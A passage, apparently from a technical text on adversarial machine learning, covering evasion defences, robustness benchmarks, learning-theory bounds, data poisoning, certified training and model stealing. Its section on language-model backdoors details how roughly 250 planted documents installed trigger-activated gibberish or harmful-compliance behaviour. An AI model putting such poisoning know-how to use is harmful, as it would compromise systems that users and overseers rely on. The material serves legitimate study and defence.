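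Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss on the training data, approximating the worst case with a few steps of projected gradient ascent. For each batch, the training program alters the examples to increase the loss at the current w, then updates w to reduce the loss on the altered examples. With ten ascent steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

For a linear model, the learner doesn't need to search for the worst change. The worst change of size ε lowers every margin y·f_w(x) by ε‖w‖₊, so the learner can apply the loss directly to the reduced margin. With ε = 0.2 in the maximum norm, the running message's margin drops from 2.5 to 1.5 and its logistic loss rises from 0.08 to 0.20. Xu and colleagues, as described by Biggio and Roli, showed that for linear support vector machines this training is the same as ordinary regularised training with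 the dual norm of the weights as the penalty, so choosing a penalty also means making an assumption about the attacker.

A spammer who changes a few words a lot is best described by the sum of changes, and its dual norm is the largest single weight. The corresponding penalty favours even weights. Compare the four-word filter with this one:

$$1.25x_1+1.25x_2-1.25x_3-1.25x_4$$

Both make one mistake on the ten training messages and score the running message at 2.5, but the total change needed to evade the filter rises from 1.25 to 2. Designers of spam filters were already spreading weights evenly before 2010, on the intuition that spammers would then have to alter more words. Biggio and Roli report that a penalty derived from the theory can do significantly better than those early rules of thumb.

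### What a certificate adds

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks that the search happens to find. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the decision. For a linear model, the distance formula provides this proof. The filter still flags the message in the running example after any change smaller than 0.5 in the maximum norm.

One approach for a neural network is to compute, layer by layer, the range that each internal value can take when the input varies within Φ, ending with the range of the final score. If that whole range lies on one side of the boundary, the input has a certificate. The computed ranges are often too wide. Suppose two internal values a and b are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.5 + a − b. The score is always 0.5, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives −0.5 to 1.5 and can't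 certify the input.

A failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that none does, but certificates and attacks together put limits on the true robust accuracy. The share of test cases that survive every known attack is an upper limit, and the share with a certificate is a lower limit. For one 2020 network on RobustBench, 32.24% of the test images have certificates and 32.64% are still classified correctly under the best known attack, so only 40 of the 10,000 images are undecided. But the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half as many as an ordinary network.

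### How robust the best models are

Most comparisons use CIFAR-10, the set of small images in ten classes, and let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. In April 2026, RobustBench gave these figures:

| Model | Unaltered images | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
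| certified network (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| first on the list (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Madry and colleagues trained the 2018 network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top-ranked one, adding 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Even the best model misclassifies about one image in four when the images are altered in ways a person would hardly notice. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is 42.66%, compared with 75.22% on unaltered images.

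Robustness also falls quickly beyond the usual limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller network design, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47% at a limit of 8, 33% at 12, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32. Guessing would get 10%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) studied the loss of ordinary accuracy in 186 models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10. In the table above, the loss looks like only one percentage point for the best model because the ordinary network there is much smaller than the one at the top.

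In a fairer comparison, with an ordinary network of the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a related design because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. Bunzel also names a different model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench has since listed a stronger attack that lowers the model's accuracy to 73.10% and moves it to second place.

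### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, who conclude from a theoretical analysis that the trade-off is inherent, and Pang and colleagues, who argue that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile the two.

In the spam example, the strict filter withstands any deletions but misclassifies two of the ten training messages, while the four-word filter misclassifies one. More data or better training would not remove this trade-off, because a spam message with all four words deleted has the same features as a harmless message that contains none of them.

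That argument is much weaker for photographs. Changing each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 rarely makes a cat look like a dog, and people easily recognise the altered pictures. A classifier that is accurate on both altered and unaltered pictures should therefore exist, though this doesn't show that anyone can train one. Bunzel reports that the average accuracy of robust models on unaltered ImageNet pictures rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Better network designs account for some of this rise, but a loss of accuracy that keeps shrinking can't have been wholly inherent to robustness.

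### What learning theory proves

The 300 million synthetic images suggest that robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. The theory measures the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on d real-valued features have a VC dimension of d + 1, so the class of four-word filters has a VC dimension of 5. Ordinary learning is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

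Cullina and colleagues extended this to evasion with a neat substitution. They replace each classifier with a corrupted version that gives a third answer, "always wrong", wherever the attacker can reach both sides of the boundary. The ordinary risk of the corrupted classifier equals the robust risk of the original. The VC dimension of the corrupted class, V, is the adversarial VC dimension, and with probability 1 − β a learner gets within α of the best robust risk in the class if the number of examples is at least

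$$C\,\frac{V\log(V/\alpha)+\log(1/\beta)}{\alpha^2}$$

where C is a constant. For linear classifiers and an attacker with a limit in any of the usual norms, V is still d + 1, so the attacker doesn't increase the amount of data that the bound asks for. If the attacker can also move without limit in k directions, V falls to d + 1 − k, since a robust classifier has to ignore those directions anyway. For other classes V can be far larger or smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. The linear result requires the attacker's changes to be reversible, so it doesn't cover a spammer who can add words but not delete them. It also concerns only how close the learner gets to the best linear filter, which may itself be easy to evade.

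Cullina and colleagues' bound is compatible with a result by Schmidt and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. For data from two round clouds of points in d dimensions, Schmidt and colleagues found that ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows at least as fast as √d/log d. They chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is unusually easy, whereas Cullina and colleagues' bound must cover the hardest distribution, for which ordinary learning already needs a lot of data.

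Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension is still enough for learning when there is an attacker, but only if the learner may be improper. A proper learner must output a classifier from the class being learned, while an improper learner may output any classifier. Proper learners suffice when there is no attacker, but Montasser and colleagues construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it sees, even though the class contains a classifier with no robust error on the data.

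Their construction gives each classifier its own flaws, which are points near legitimate cases that the classifier mislabels. A learner can check for flaws only near the examples it has seen, so it may pick a classifier that the attacker can fool on new cases. In the simplest version no two classifiers share a flaw, so a majority vote of any three has none. The vote is not in the original class of classifiers, so a learner that outputs it is improper.

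Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class with a finite VC dimension, and for every attacker, some improper learner succeeds, though it sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. The need for an improper learner matters for adversarial training, which is proper because it looks for the best network of a given design. The class used to prove that proper learners can fail is artificial, so the proof does not show that adversarial training of neural networks must fail. But the usual argument that low training error carries over to new cases no longer applies automatically. Montasser and colleagues note that in practice robust error carries over less well than ordinary error.

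### Predictions without classes

A model that estimates a price has no decision boundary to cross, so the attacker picks a target value and tries to bring the estimate close to it. For a linear model, the distance formula still applies, so raising the estimate by t takes a change of size t/‖w‖₊.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, apply the idea to models that keep a probability distribution over their parameters instead of a single w. Such a model predicts a whole distribution of outcomes y. Some earlier studies had suggested that Bayesian methods might resist attacks by nature. With g the quantity of interest, such as the price, and G* the attacker's target, the problem is

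$$\min_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,g(x',y)\,]-G^*\big)^2$$

The gradient is a product of two averages, which the attacker estimates from separate random samples because using the same sample for both would bias the product. The attacker then runs projected gradient search as before, but to minimize the objective instead of maximizing it. On California house prices, with twice the average price as the target, the typical gap between prediction and target fell from 2.27 to 0.36 after a Euclidean change of at most 0.2, and to 0.025 after a change of 0.5. The attack was less effective on a model of buildings' heating needs, where the gap fell only from 5.96 to 3.52 after a change of 0.5.

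Arce and colleagues also attack the model's uncertainty estimates. They trained a Bayesian network on handwritten digits. It was normally unsure about pictures of letters, so its uncertainty could be used to spot foreign images. Small changes to the images made it unsure about digits too, nearly removing the difference. Making it confident about letters was harder. They expected such attacks to achieve little in a simple regression with plenty of data, where most of the uncertainty comes from noise that changes to the features cannot affect. With only ten training examples, the attack could raise the uncertainty by moving the input away from the training data.

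Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, propose a defence for regression models. Their example of an attacker is a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. The learner trains on ordinary data plus a few cases that a simulated attacker has altered. When several alterations would serve the attacker equally well, the learner assumes the attacker will choose the one that harms it most. In tests on wine ratings and house prices, with a tenth of the test cases altered, the method beat both ordinary regression and an earlier game-based method. The gain was largest when the simulated attacker controlled only one or two training cases, and with many more the error rose to roughly that of ordinary regression. The paper describes no data apart from the training and test sets, so they seem to have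 chosen the best settings by test error, which would make the method look better than it is.

To keep the lies plausible, Benfield and colleagues require the altered features to have a high cosine similarity to the true ones. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between features. If an owner raises every reported figure by 10%, the estimate of the paper's linear model also rises by 10%, but the similarity is still 1.

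## Influence over training data: poisoning attacks

A causative attacker can add examples to the training data or alter those already there. The attacker may never see the finished model. The damage is in the parameters w, so it affects everyone who uses the model.

Take a detector that watches readings from a machine. It uses the mean of its training readings as a centre and flags any new reading more than 3 away from it. The 95 clean training readings have a mean of 0, so the detector flags a reading of 4. An attacker who wants that reading accepted has to move the centre to at least 1. If the attacker adds m readings with the value v, the centre becomes mv/(95 + m), which reaches 1 when

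$$m \ge \frac{95}{v-1}$$

A single reading of 96 would be enough, but if the sensor can't report more than 10, the attacker needs 11 readings at 10. If the owner discards every training reading more than 3 from the original centre, the attacker does best by placing readings exactly 3 away, and needs 48 of them.

| Detector | Where the poison goes | Readings needed | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
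| no filter | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| discards readings more than 3 from the original centre | 3 | 48 | 34% |
| discards readings more than 3 from the current centre | always 3 above the current centre | 38 | 29% |
| uses the median, no filter | anywhere above 1 | about 65 | about 41% |

In the third row, the owner updates the centre after every accepted reading and no longer knows the original centre, so the attacker can push the filter along with the centre. The last row assumes that the clean readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The median does not depend on how far away a reading is, so the attacker gains nothing from extreme values.

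In all four rows, the number of readings the attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of clean readings. With 9,500 clean readings instead of 95, and no filter, the attacker would need 1,056 readings of 10.

### Differentiating through training

The detector's centre has a simple formula, but most models get their parameters from a training program. In the attacker's two-line problem, the attacker moves first and the second line is the learner's training. To solve it, the attacker replaces that line with a condition that holds wherever training ends. At the minimum of the learner's objective, its gradient is zero:

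$$g(w,a)=\nabla_w\big[\hat R(w,D_a)+\lambda\rho(w)\big]=0$$

If the attacker moves a planted example slightly, w has to shift by just enough to keep g at zero. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of the learner's objective with respect to w. Differentiating the condition gives the shift in w, and from that the gradient of the attacker's objective:

$$\frac{dw}{da}=-H^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\qquad\qquad \nabla_a A=-\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_w A$$

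Training the detector minimises half the sum of squared distances from the readings to the centre. H is then the number of readings, 95 + m, and ∂g/∂a is −1 for each planted reading. So raising one planted reading by 1 raises the centre by 1/(95 + m), as expected, since the centre is the mean of the readings.

The attacker searches much as in evasion, moving the planted examples a small step along the gradient and projecting them back into Φ, but has to retrain the learner before the next step. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's 2012 attack on support vector machines worked this way, differentiating the conditions that hold at the trained machine's optimum and moving a planted example to raise the loss on separate validation data. Such a search may stop at an attack that is only better than its neighbours, so a defender can't use it to determine how bad the worst attack would be.

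Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, try to close that gap for a model much like the four-word filter. Their attacker adds a fixed number of examples, half with each label, and chooses only their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data. The learner's penalty on squared weights makes the minimum unique, so replacing training with the condition g = 0 gives an equivalent problem.

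The condition is still awkward for a program that looks for the global optimum, because it contains the S-shaped sigmoid function, which turns scores into probabilities. Moreira Costa and colleagues remove the sigmoid with an inequality that holds for every score θ and every α between 0 and 1:

$$\ln(1+e^{\theta})+\alpha\ln\alpha+(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)-\alpha\theta\;\ge\;0$$

The left side is zero only when α is the sigmoid of θ. They introduce one α for each example and require the left sides to sum to at most zero. Since none can be negative, all must be zero, so every α must take its correct value. After a further change of variables, the only difficult terms left are products of two variables, which the solver can handle by splitting the variables' ranges into smaller and smaller pieces.

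They first ran an ordinary local search on eight datasets, adding 5% to 20% as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones. On a set of e-mails, 5% poison cut the spam filter's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and 20% did hardly any more harm. Raising the poison from 5% to 20% increased the accuracy loss from 13 points to 29 on banknotes and from 1 to 10 on breast cancer samples. Accuracy in predicting the stock market's direction barely fell, but the clean model was right only 51% of the time. The attacker could choose combinations of features that no real e-mail or banknote has, so these figures may overstate the danger.

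None of the 128 runs searching for the global optimum proved within an hour that it had found the best attack, though the largest training set had only 1,380 examples. The new formulation did produce better upper limits on the damage. With 5% poison in the e-mail data, the best known attack raised the clean loss to 913, and no attack with that budget can raise it above about 967. For the breast cancer data, the upper limit was still 62% above what the best known attack achieved. These limits are more useful to a defender than the attacks, because they also cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

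### Stealth, and the trouble with deep networks

An attacker may prefer a weaker attack that nobody notices. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, put this preference into the attacker's objective:

$$\alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}},w(a))-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R}(a)$$

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the attacker sets, L is the model's error on clean validation data, and 𝓡 is the risk of detection. By definition, 𝓡 is lowest for points about one typical error away from the clean regression line. Like the readings placed at exactly 3, such points each do less harm but look ordinary.

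Most of the defences that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested against the stealthiest of these attacks gave worse predictions than using no defence. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly keeps the examples that the model fits best, so it can discard genuine examples and keep planted ones when the poison lies close to the clean data. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model, but not the defence. Stealthy attacks also need more planted points, but the researchers think an attacker could often plant enough, because a company's sensors tend to come from a few suppliers and share the same flaws.

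The bilevel problem has been described as strongly NP-hard, and for deep networks even the gradient of the attacker's objective is hard to compute. Training stops short of the minimum, so g, the gradient of the training loss, is not zero at the end. A network can also have many equally good settings of its weights w, so the trained weights w(a) may jump when the attacker moves an example. For a network with 600 million parameters, the Hessian H would have 3.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, though some methods avoid writing it out. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by running a limited number of training steps and differentiating back through them, which gives an estimate of the gradient. They tested this on feed-forward networks that predict loan rates and heart disease, which are much smaller than large language models.

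An attacker who can't compute the best poison can still write examples that demonstrate the behaviour they want. The experiments on language models described below did this without using gradients of the attacker's objective.

### Availability attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

Cinà's *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* counts indiscriminate poisoning as a violation of availability, and targeted poisoning and backdoors as violations of integrity. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs, whereas a backdoor makes it fail on any input that carries a trigger. Poisoning can also make the model leak more about its training data.

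The dictionary attack that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out on SpamBayes is indiscriminate. The attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary of words, and users correctly mark it as spam. A filter of this kind scores each word by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in wanted mail. If the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each type, and "invoice" occurs in 40 wanted messages and 5 spams, the word's spam score is 0.11. After 100 dictionary messages, about 1% of the training data, the word occurs in 105 of 5,100 spams and its score rises to 0.72.

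The same 100 messages raise the score of a word that occurs in 4,000 messages of each type only from 0.500 to 0.501. But ordinary mail contains many less common words, and the attack raises all their scores at once, so the attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will write. The focused attack on a rival's bid works the same way but uses far fewer words.

For a backdoor, let τ(x) be the input x with the trigger added and t the output the attacker wants. The objective is

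$$\max_{a\in\Phi}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f_{w(a)}(\tau(x))=t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(w(a))\le R(w)+\delta$$

A backdoor attack requires both kinds of influence, since the attacker adds examples to the training data and must later get the trigger into an input. But the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs to attack.

Suppose the four-word filter also has a feature x₅ for the meaningless string "qzv7", which no ordinary message contains. The spammer opens some accounts with the mail provider, sends them spam that contains the string, and marks it as wanted. If the next retraining gives x₅ a weight of −4, any spam with "winner", "prize" and the string scores 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and gets through. Messages without the string are classified as before, so tests on clean messages don't detect the attack.

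The clean messages also do nothing to prevent this, because each example pulls on a weight in proportion to the value of that weight's feature, and x₅ is 0 in every clean message. However many clean messages there are, only the planted messages and the regularisation penalty act directly on the weight. In the detector, by contrast, every clean reading pulls the centre back.

A trigger can be an ordinary feature of text as well as an odd string. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes attacks triggered by a sentence's grammar or by any text about political issues. Such triggers also occur in clean data, which would train the model to respond normally to them, counteracting the poisoned examples.

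### The 250-document experiment

Language models train largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe the amount of text an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training data, and one earlier experiment set it at 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, so if an attack needed a fixed percentage, poisoning would become harder as models grow.

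Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and training set size, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the training with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

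The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

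The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

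| Budget | Documents for the 600M model | Documents for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| 0.0035% of tokens | 250 | about 5,400 |
| what the attack needed | between 100 and 250 | between 100 and 250 |

For this kind of attack, a budget stated as a percentage exaggerates the difficulty of poisoning a large model. It also distorts comparisons between models, because a plot of success against the share of planted data makes the largest model appear about 20 times easier to poison than the smallest, although the attacker does the same work in both cases. A larger training set also gives the attacker more places to put the documents. A percentage is the right measure for the detector and the dictionary attack, because there the clean examples compete with the planted ones.

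Other experiments support the main result. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The samples were less effective when packed into a few training steps. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

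They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed, which rises by only three or four according to a formula they fitted to the results. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size they tested.

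The near-constant number of poisoned examples an attack needs still depends on training conditions. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% attack success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards cut the success rate almost to zero.

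The larger doubt is whether such a backdoor would survive until the model reaches users. Continued clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues then trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They did not put the 72 models through realistic safety training. Earlier studies they cite had mixed results. In one, backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In another, backdoors persisted better in larger models but had not been planted during pretraining.

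Producing gibberish is also simple to learn. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code for one company might take many more examples, and the number can't be inferred from these tests. The evidence is strong that the number of examples needed for simple backdoors stays flat over a 40-fold range of training data sizes, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could compromise a finished commercial assistant.

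### How much harm the theory allows

Learning theorists had studied malicious training data long before language models. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analyse a setting in which each training example is, with probability η, one that an adversary has chosen. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. However many examples the learner sees, it can't be sure of an error below

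$$\varepsilon=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

For η = 5% this is about 5.3%. The argument uses two candidate rules that disagree about one kind of message, which makes up 5.26% of all mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 9,500 are clean, and about 500 of those are of the disputed kind and carry the true label. The adversary supplies the other 500 messages, all of the disputed kind but with the opposite label. The learner therefore sees the two labels equally often, and would see the same data if the other rule were true. If it picks the wrong rule, it misclassifies 5.26% of all mail.

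This limit applies to the worst distribution of cases. If no group of disputed messages is that large, the same poison may do less damage. Getting close to the limit also takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the actual noise rate and the highest rate at which the desired accuracy is possible. Cutting that distance to a tenth raises this minimum a hundredfold.

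In Kearns and Li's model, known as malicious noise, the adversary can corrupt only a random subset of the examples. An attacker who has broken into a database could see all the examples before choosing which to corrupt. Theorists call this stronger attack nasty noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the difference hardly matters when computing time is unlimited. If some rule in the class is perfect, the learner can try every rule and keep the one that agrees with the most examples, and its error will be at most a constant times the noise rate η under either attack.

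For efficient algorithms, whether nasty noise is harder to tolerate than malicious noise depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs. If it must, Blanc and colleagues prove that any class it can learn efficiently under malicious noise, where the adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples, can also be learned efficiently at the same noise rate under nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. If the distribution is known in advance, the tolerable rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography. One reason is that a learner can sometimes detect malicious noise when the same input appears with both labels, because the adversary must have supplied at least one of the two. Under nasty noise, the adversary can avoid leaving such evidence by choosing which examples to corrupt.

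The theory is consistent with the 250-document result because it limits the average error over P, and a trigger phrase practically never occurs in P. A model could have near-zero average error and still produce gibberish every time the trigger appears.

### Targeted poisoning and the need for randomness

An attacker who cares about a single test case can direct every change to the training data at that case. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the training set and one test case, then alters up to a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner get that case wrong. The lowest achievable error depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of the richness of the class of rules. Earlier work had shown that this error is of the order of dη when some rule in the class is perfect. The paper shows that when no rule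 is perfect, the error above that of the best rule is of the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

For filters like the four-word one, d is 5. With 1% of the data poisoned, dη is 0.05 and √(dη) is about 0.22. Both formulas omit constants, so these values are only rough guides, but a targeted attacker can clearly cause far more error when the data are imperfect. More training data doesn't remove the extra error if the attacker still controls the same fraction.

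To get near this rate, the learner has to make random choices. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%, even with a small budget. For example, a deterministic learner might predict the next toss of a fair coin by choosing the side that came up more often in 10,000 earlier tosses. Without an attacker, it is wrong half the time, as any learner would be. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can alter 150 of the earlier ones (1.5%) can almost always make the learner predict the wrong side. The learner is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

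Suppose instead that the learner draws a threshold at random between 40% and 60% and predicts heads if the share of heads is above it. An attacker who can change 1% of the tosses moves the share by one percentage point. This changes the prediction only if the threshold lies within that one point, which has a probability of 5%, so the error on a fair coin rises from 50% to 55%. When the coin is slightly biased, the random threshold adds up to 2.5 percentage points of error even without an attack, because the learner sometimes bets against the likelier side. A wider range of thresholds would give more protection but add more of this error, and balancing the two produces the square root in the formula.

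The protection holds even if the attacker sees the threshold before altering the data. Knowing the threshold helps only if the share of heads happens to lie close to it, which the attacker can't arrange because the coin's bias was fixed before the learner drew the threshold. Chornomaz and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can do as well against an attacker who sees its random choices as against one who doesn't.

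The learner for other classes picks a rule at random, giving exponentially more weight to rules with fewer training errors. Doing this exactly requires computing a weight for every rule. A computer could do that for the 65,536 filters on four words, but not for every possible setting of a large neural network's parameters.

### Certified training

A defender can also try to certify a model's decision, which means proving that poisoning within a given budget would not have changed it. For the detector, suppose an attacker may have added up to five readings, and the filter keeps them within 3 of the original centre. The centre then lies between −0.15 and 0.15, since five readings of 3 among 100 move it by 0.15. The detector is certain to flag a reading of 4 and accept a reading of 2.8, but its decision on 3.1 cannot be certified. Without the filter, five readings of 20 would be enough to make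 the detector accept the reading of 4.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does the same for models trained by gradient steps. At each step, the method computes a region containing every value the parameters could have reached under any allowed change to the data. At the end of training, it checks whether all the models in the region make the same prediction on a given input. The attacker may know the data and the network's design and starting values. The method covers small changes to many examples and arbitrary changes to a few.

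As with certificates against evasion, the computed ranges can be too wide, so a model may be safe without getting a certificate. In training, the excess width also builds up from step to step. Suppose training shrinks a weight by a tenth at each step, from w to w − 0.1w. If w starts between −1 and 1, the true range after one step is −0.9 to 0.9. A program that treats w and 0.1w as unrelated quantities gets −1.1 to 1.1. After 50 steps the true range has shrunk to about ±0.005, while the computed one has grown to about ±117. Sosnin and colleagues reduce the excess width with mixed-integer programming, which is more exact but takes more computation.

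They also review methods that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and take a majority vote. One planted example can affect only one model. If 80 of 100 models vote for the right answer, an attacker with 29 planted examples can change at most 29 of those votes, so the right answer still wins by at least 51 to 49. This works with any kind of model, but training so many models takes a lot of computation, and each sees only a fraction of the data. To guarantee an answer against 250 planted documents, the owner would need at least 501 models, all of which gave that answer before the attack. If 260 billion tokens of text were split among them, each model would get about 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

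## Attacks by query: inferring training data and copying models

An attacker who changes nothing and only reads a trained model's answers has an estimation problem. With the secret s, the queries q and the guessing rule g as before, and ℓ for the error of the guess, the attacker solves

$$\min_{(q,g)\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(s,\,g(f_w(q)))\,]\quad\text{with at most } n \text{ queries}$$

If s is whether a certain message was in D, then ℓ is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. If s is the whole model, ℓ is the average difference between the attacker's copy and the original. In that case the attacker is a learner, and the model takes the place of the unknown source P. The model is easier to learn from than a natural source, because the attacker chooses the inputs and the answers contain no noise unless the provider adds some.

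### Copying a model

If the four-word filter shows its score, the five messages needed to copy it are an empty one and one for each word:

| Message | Score shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| empty | −1 | intercept is −1 |
| "winner" | 1 | weight is 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| "prize" | 0.5 | weight is 1.5 |
| "meeting" | −2 | weight is −1 |
| "agenda" | −1.5 | weight is −0.5 |

Copying a linear filter with 1,000 words takes 1,001 queries. If the provider shows a probability p instead of a score, as with logistic regression, the attacker first computes ln(p/(1 − p)) to recover the score.

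In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues stole whole models, including logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks, from commercial online services. According to Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), stealing a classifier of handwritten digits took 100 queries and cost less than a dollar.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two goals for an attacker copying a model: accuracy, where the copy does the task as well as the original, and fidelity, where it gives the same answer on every input. A rival company wants accuracy, while a spammer who plans to practise on the copy wants fidelity, because the spammer hopes to exploit the original's mistakes. Fidelity is hard to achieve for neural networks. Nobody can recover the exact parameters w from the answers, since reordering a network's internal units changes w but no output. NIST reports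 that even finding some network that always agrees with the original is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in the worst case.

### Adding noise to the answers

Adding random noise to the scores would do little to deter this theft, because the attacker can average the noise out. Suppose the provider adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each answer. If the attacker sends each of the five messages 50 times and averages the scores, the noise in each estimated weight falls to a standard deviation of 0.1. The theft then takes 250 queries instead of five.

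Averaging works because the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next. But the provider chooses the noise and can make it dependent across answers, which breaks ordinary learning theory's assumption of independent observations. Wang, Yang and Ding built their Model Privacy framework on this fact. They judge a defence by the error left in the attacker's copy, given a limit on how much the noise may degrade the answers for honest users.

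For a function of two inputs that changes at a limited rate, their results imply that the copy's squared error after n queries shrinks like 1/n with no defence, 1/√n with independent noise, and n^(−γ) with noise whose correlation decays slowly, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2 and 10,000 queries, the errors are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.16, ignoring constants. Both kinds of noise make honest users' answers equally noisy.

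The extreme case is to add the same constant, say 0.3, to every score. Averaging cannot remove it, and Wang, Yang and Ding prove that against a thief who copies by averaging nearby answers, no defence that makes users' scores equally inaccurate does better by more than a constant factor. But if the filter still acts on its true scores, a spammer can detect the added constant, because the message with "winner" and "meeting" shows a score of 0.3 and yet gets through.

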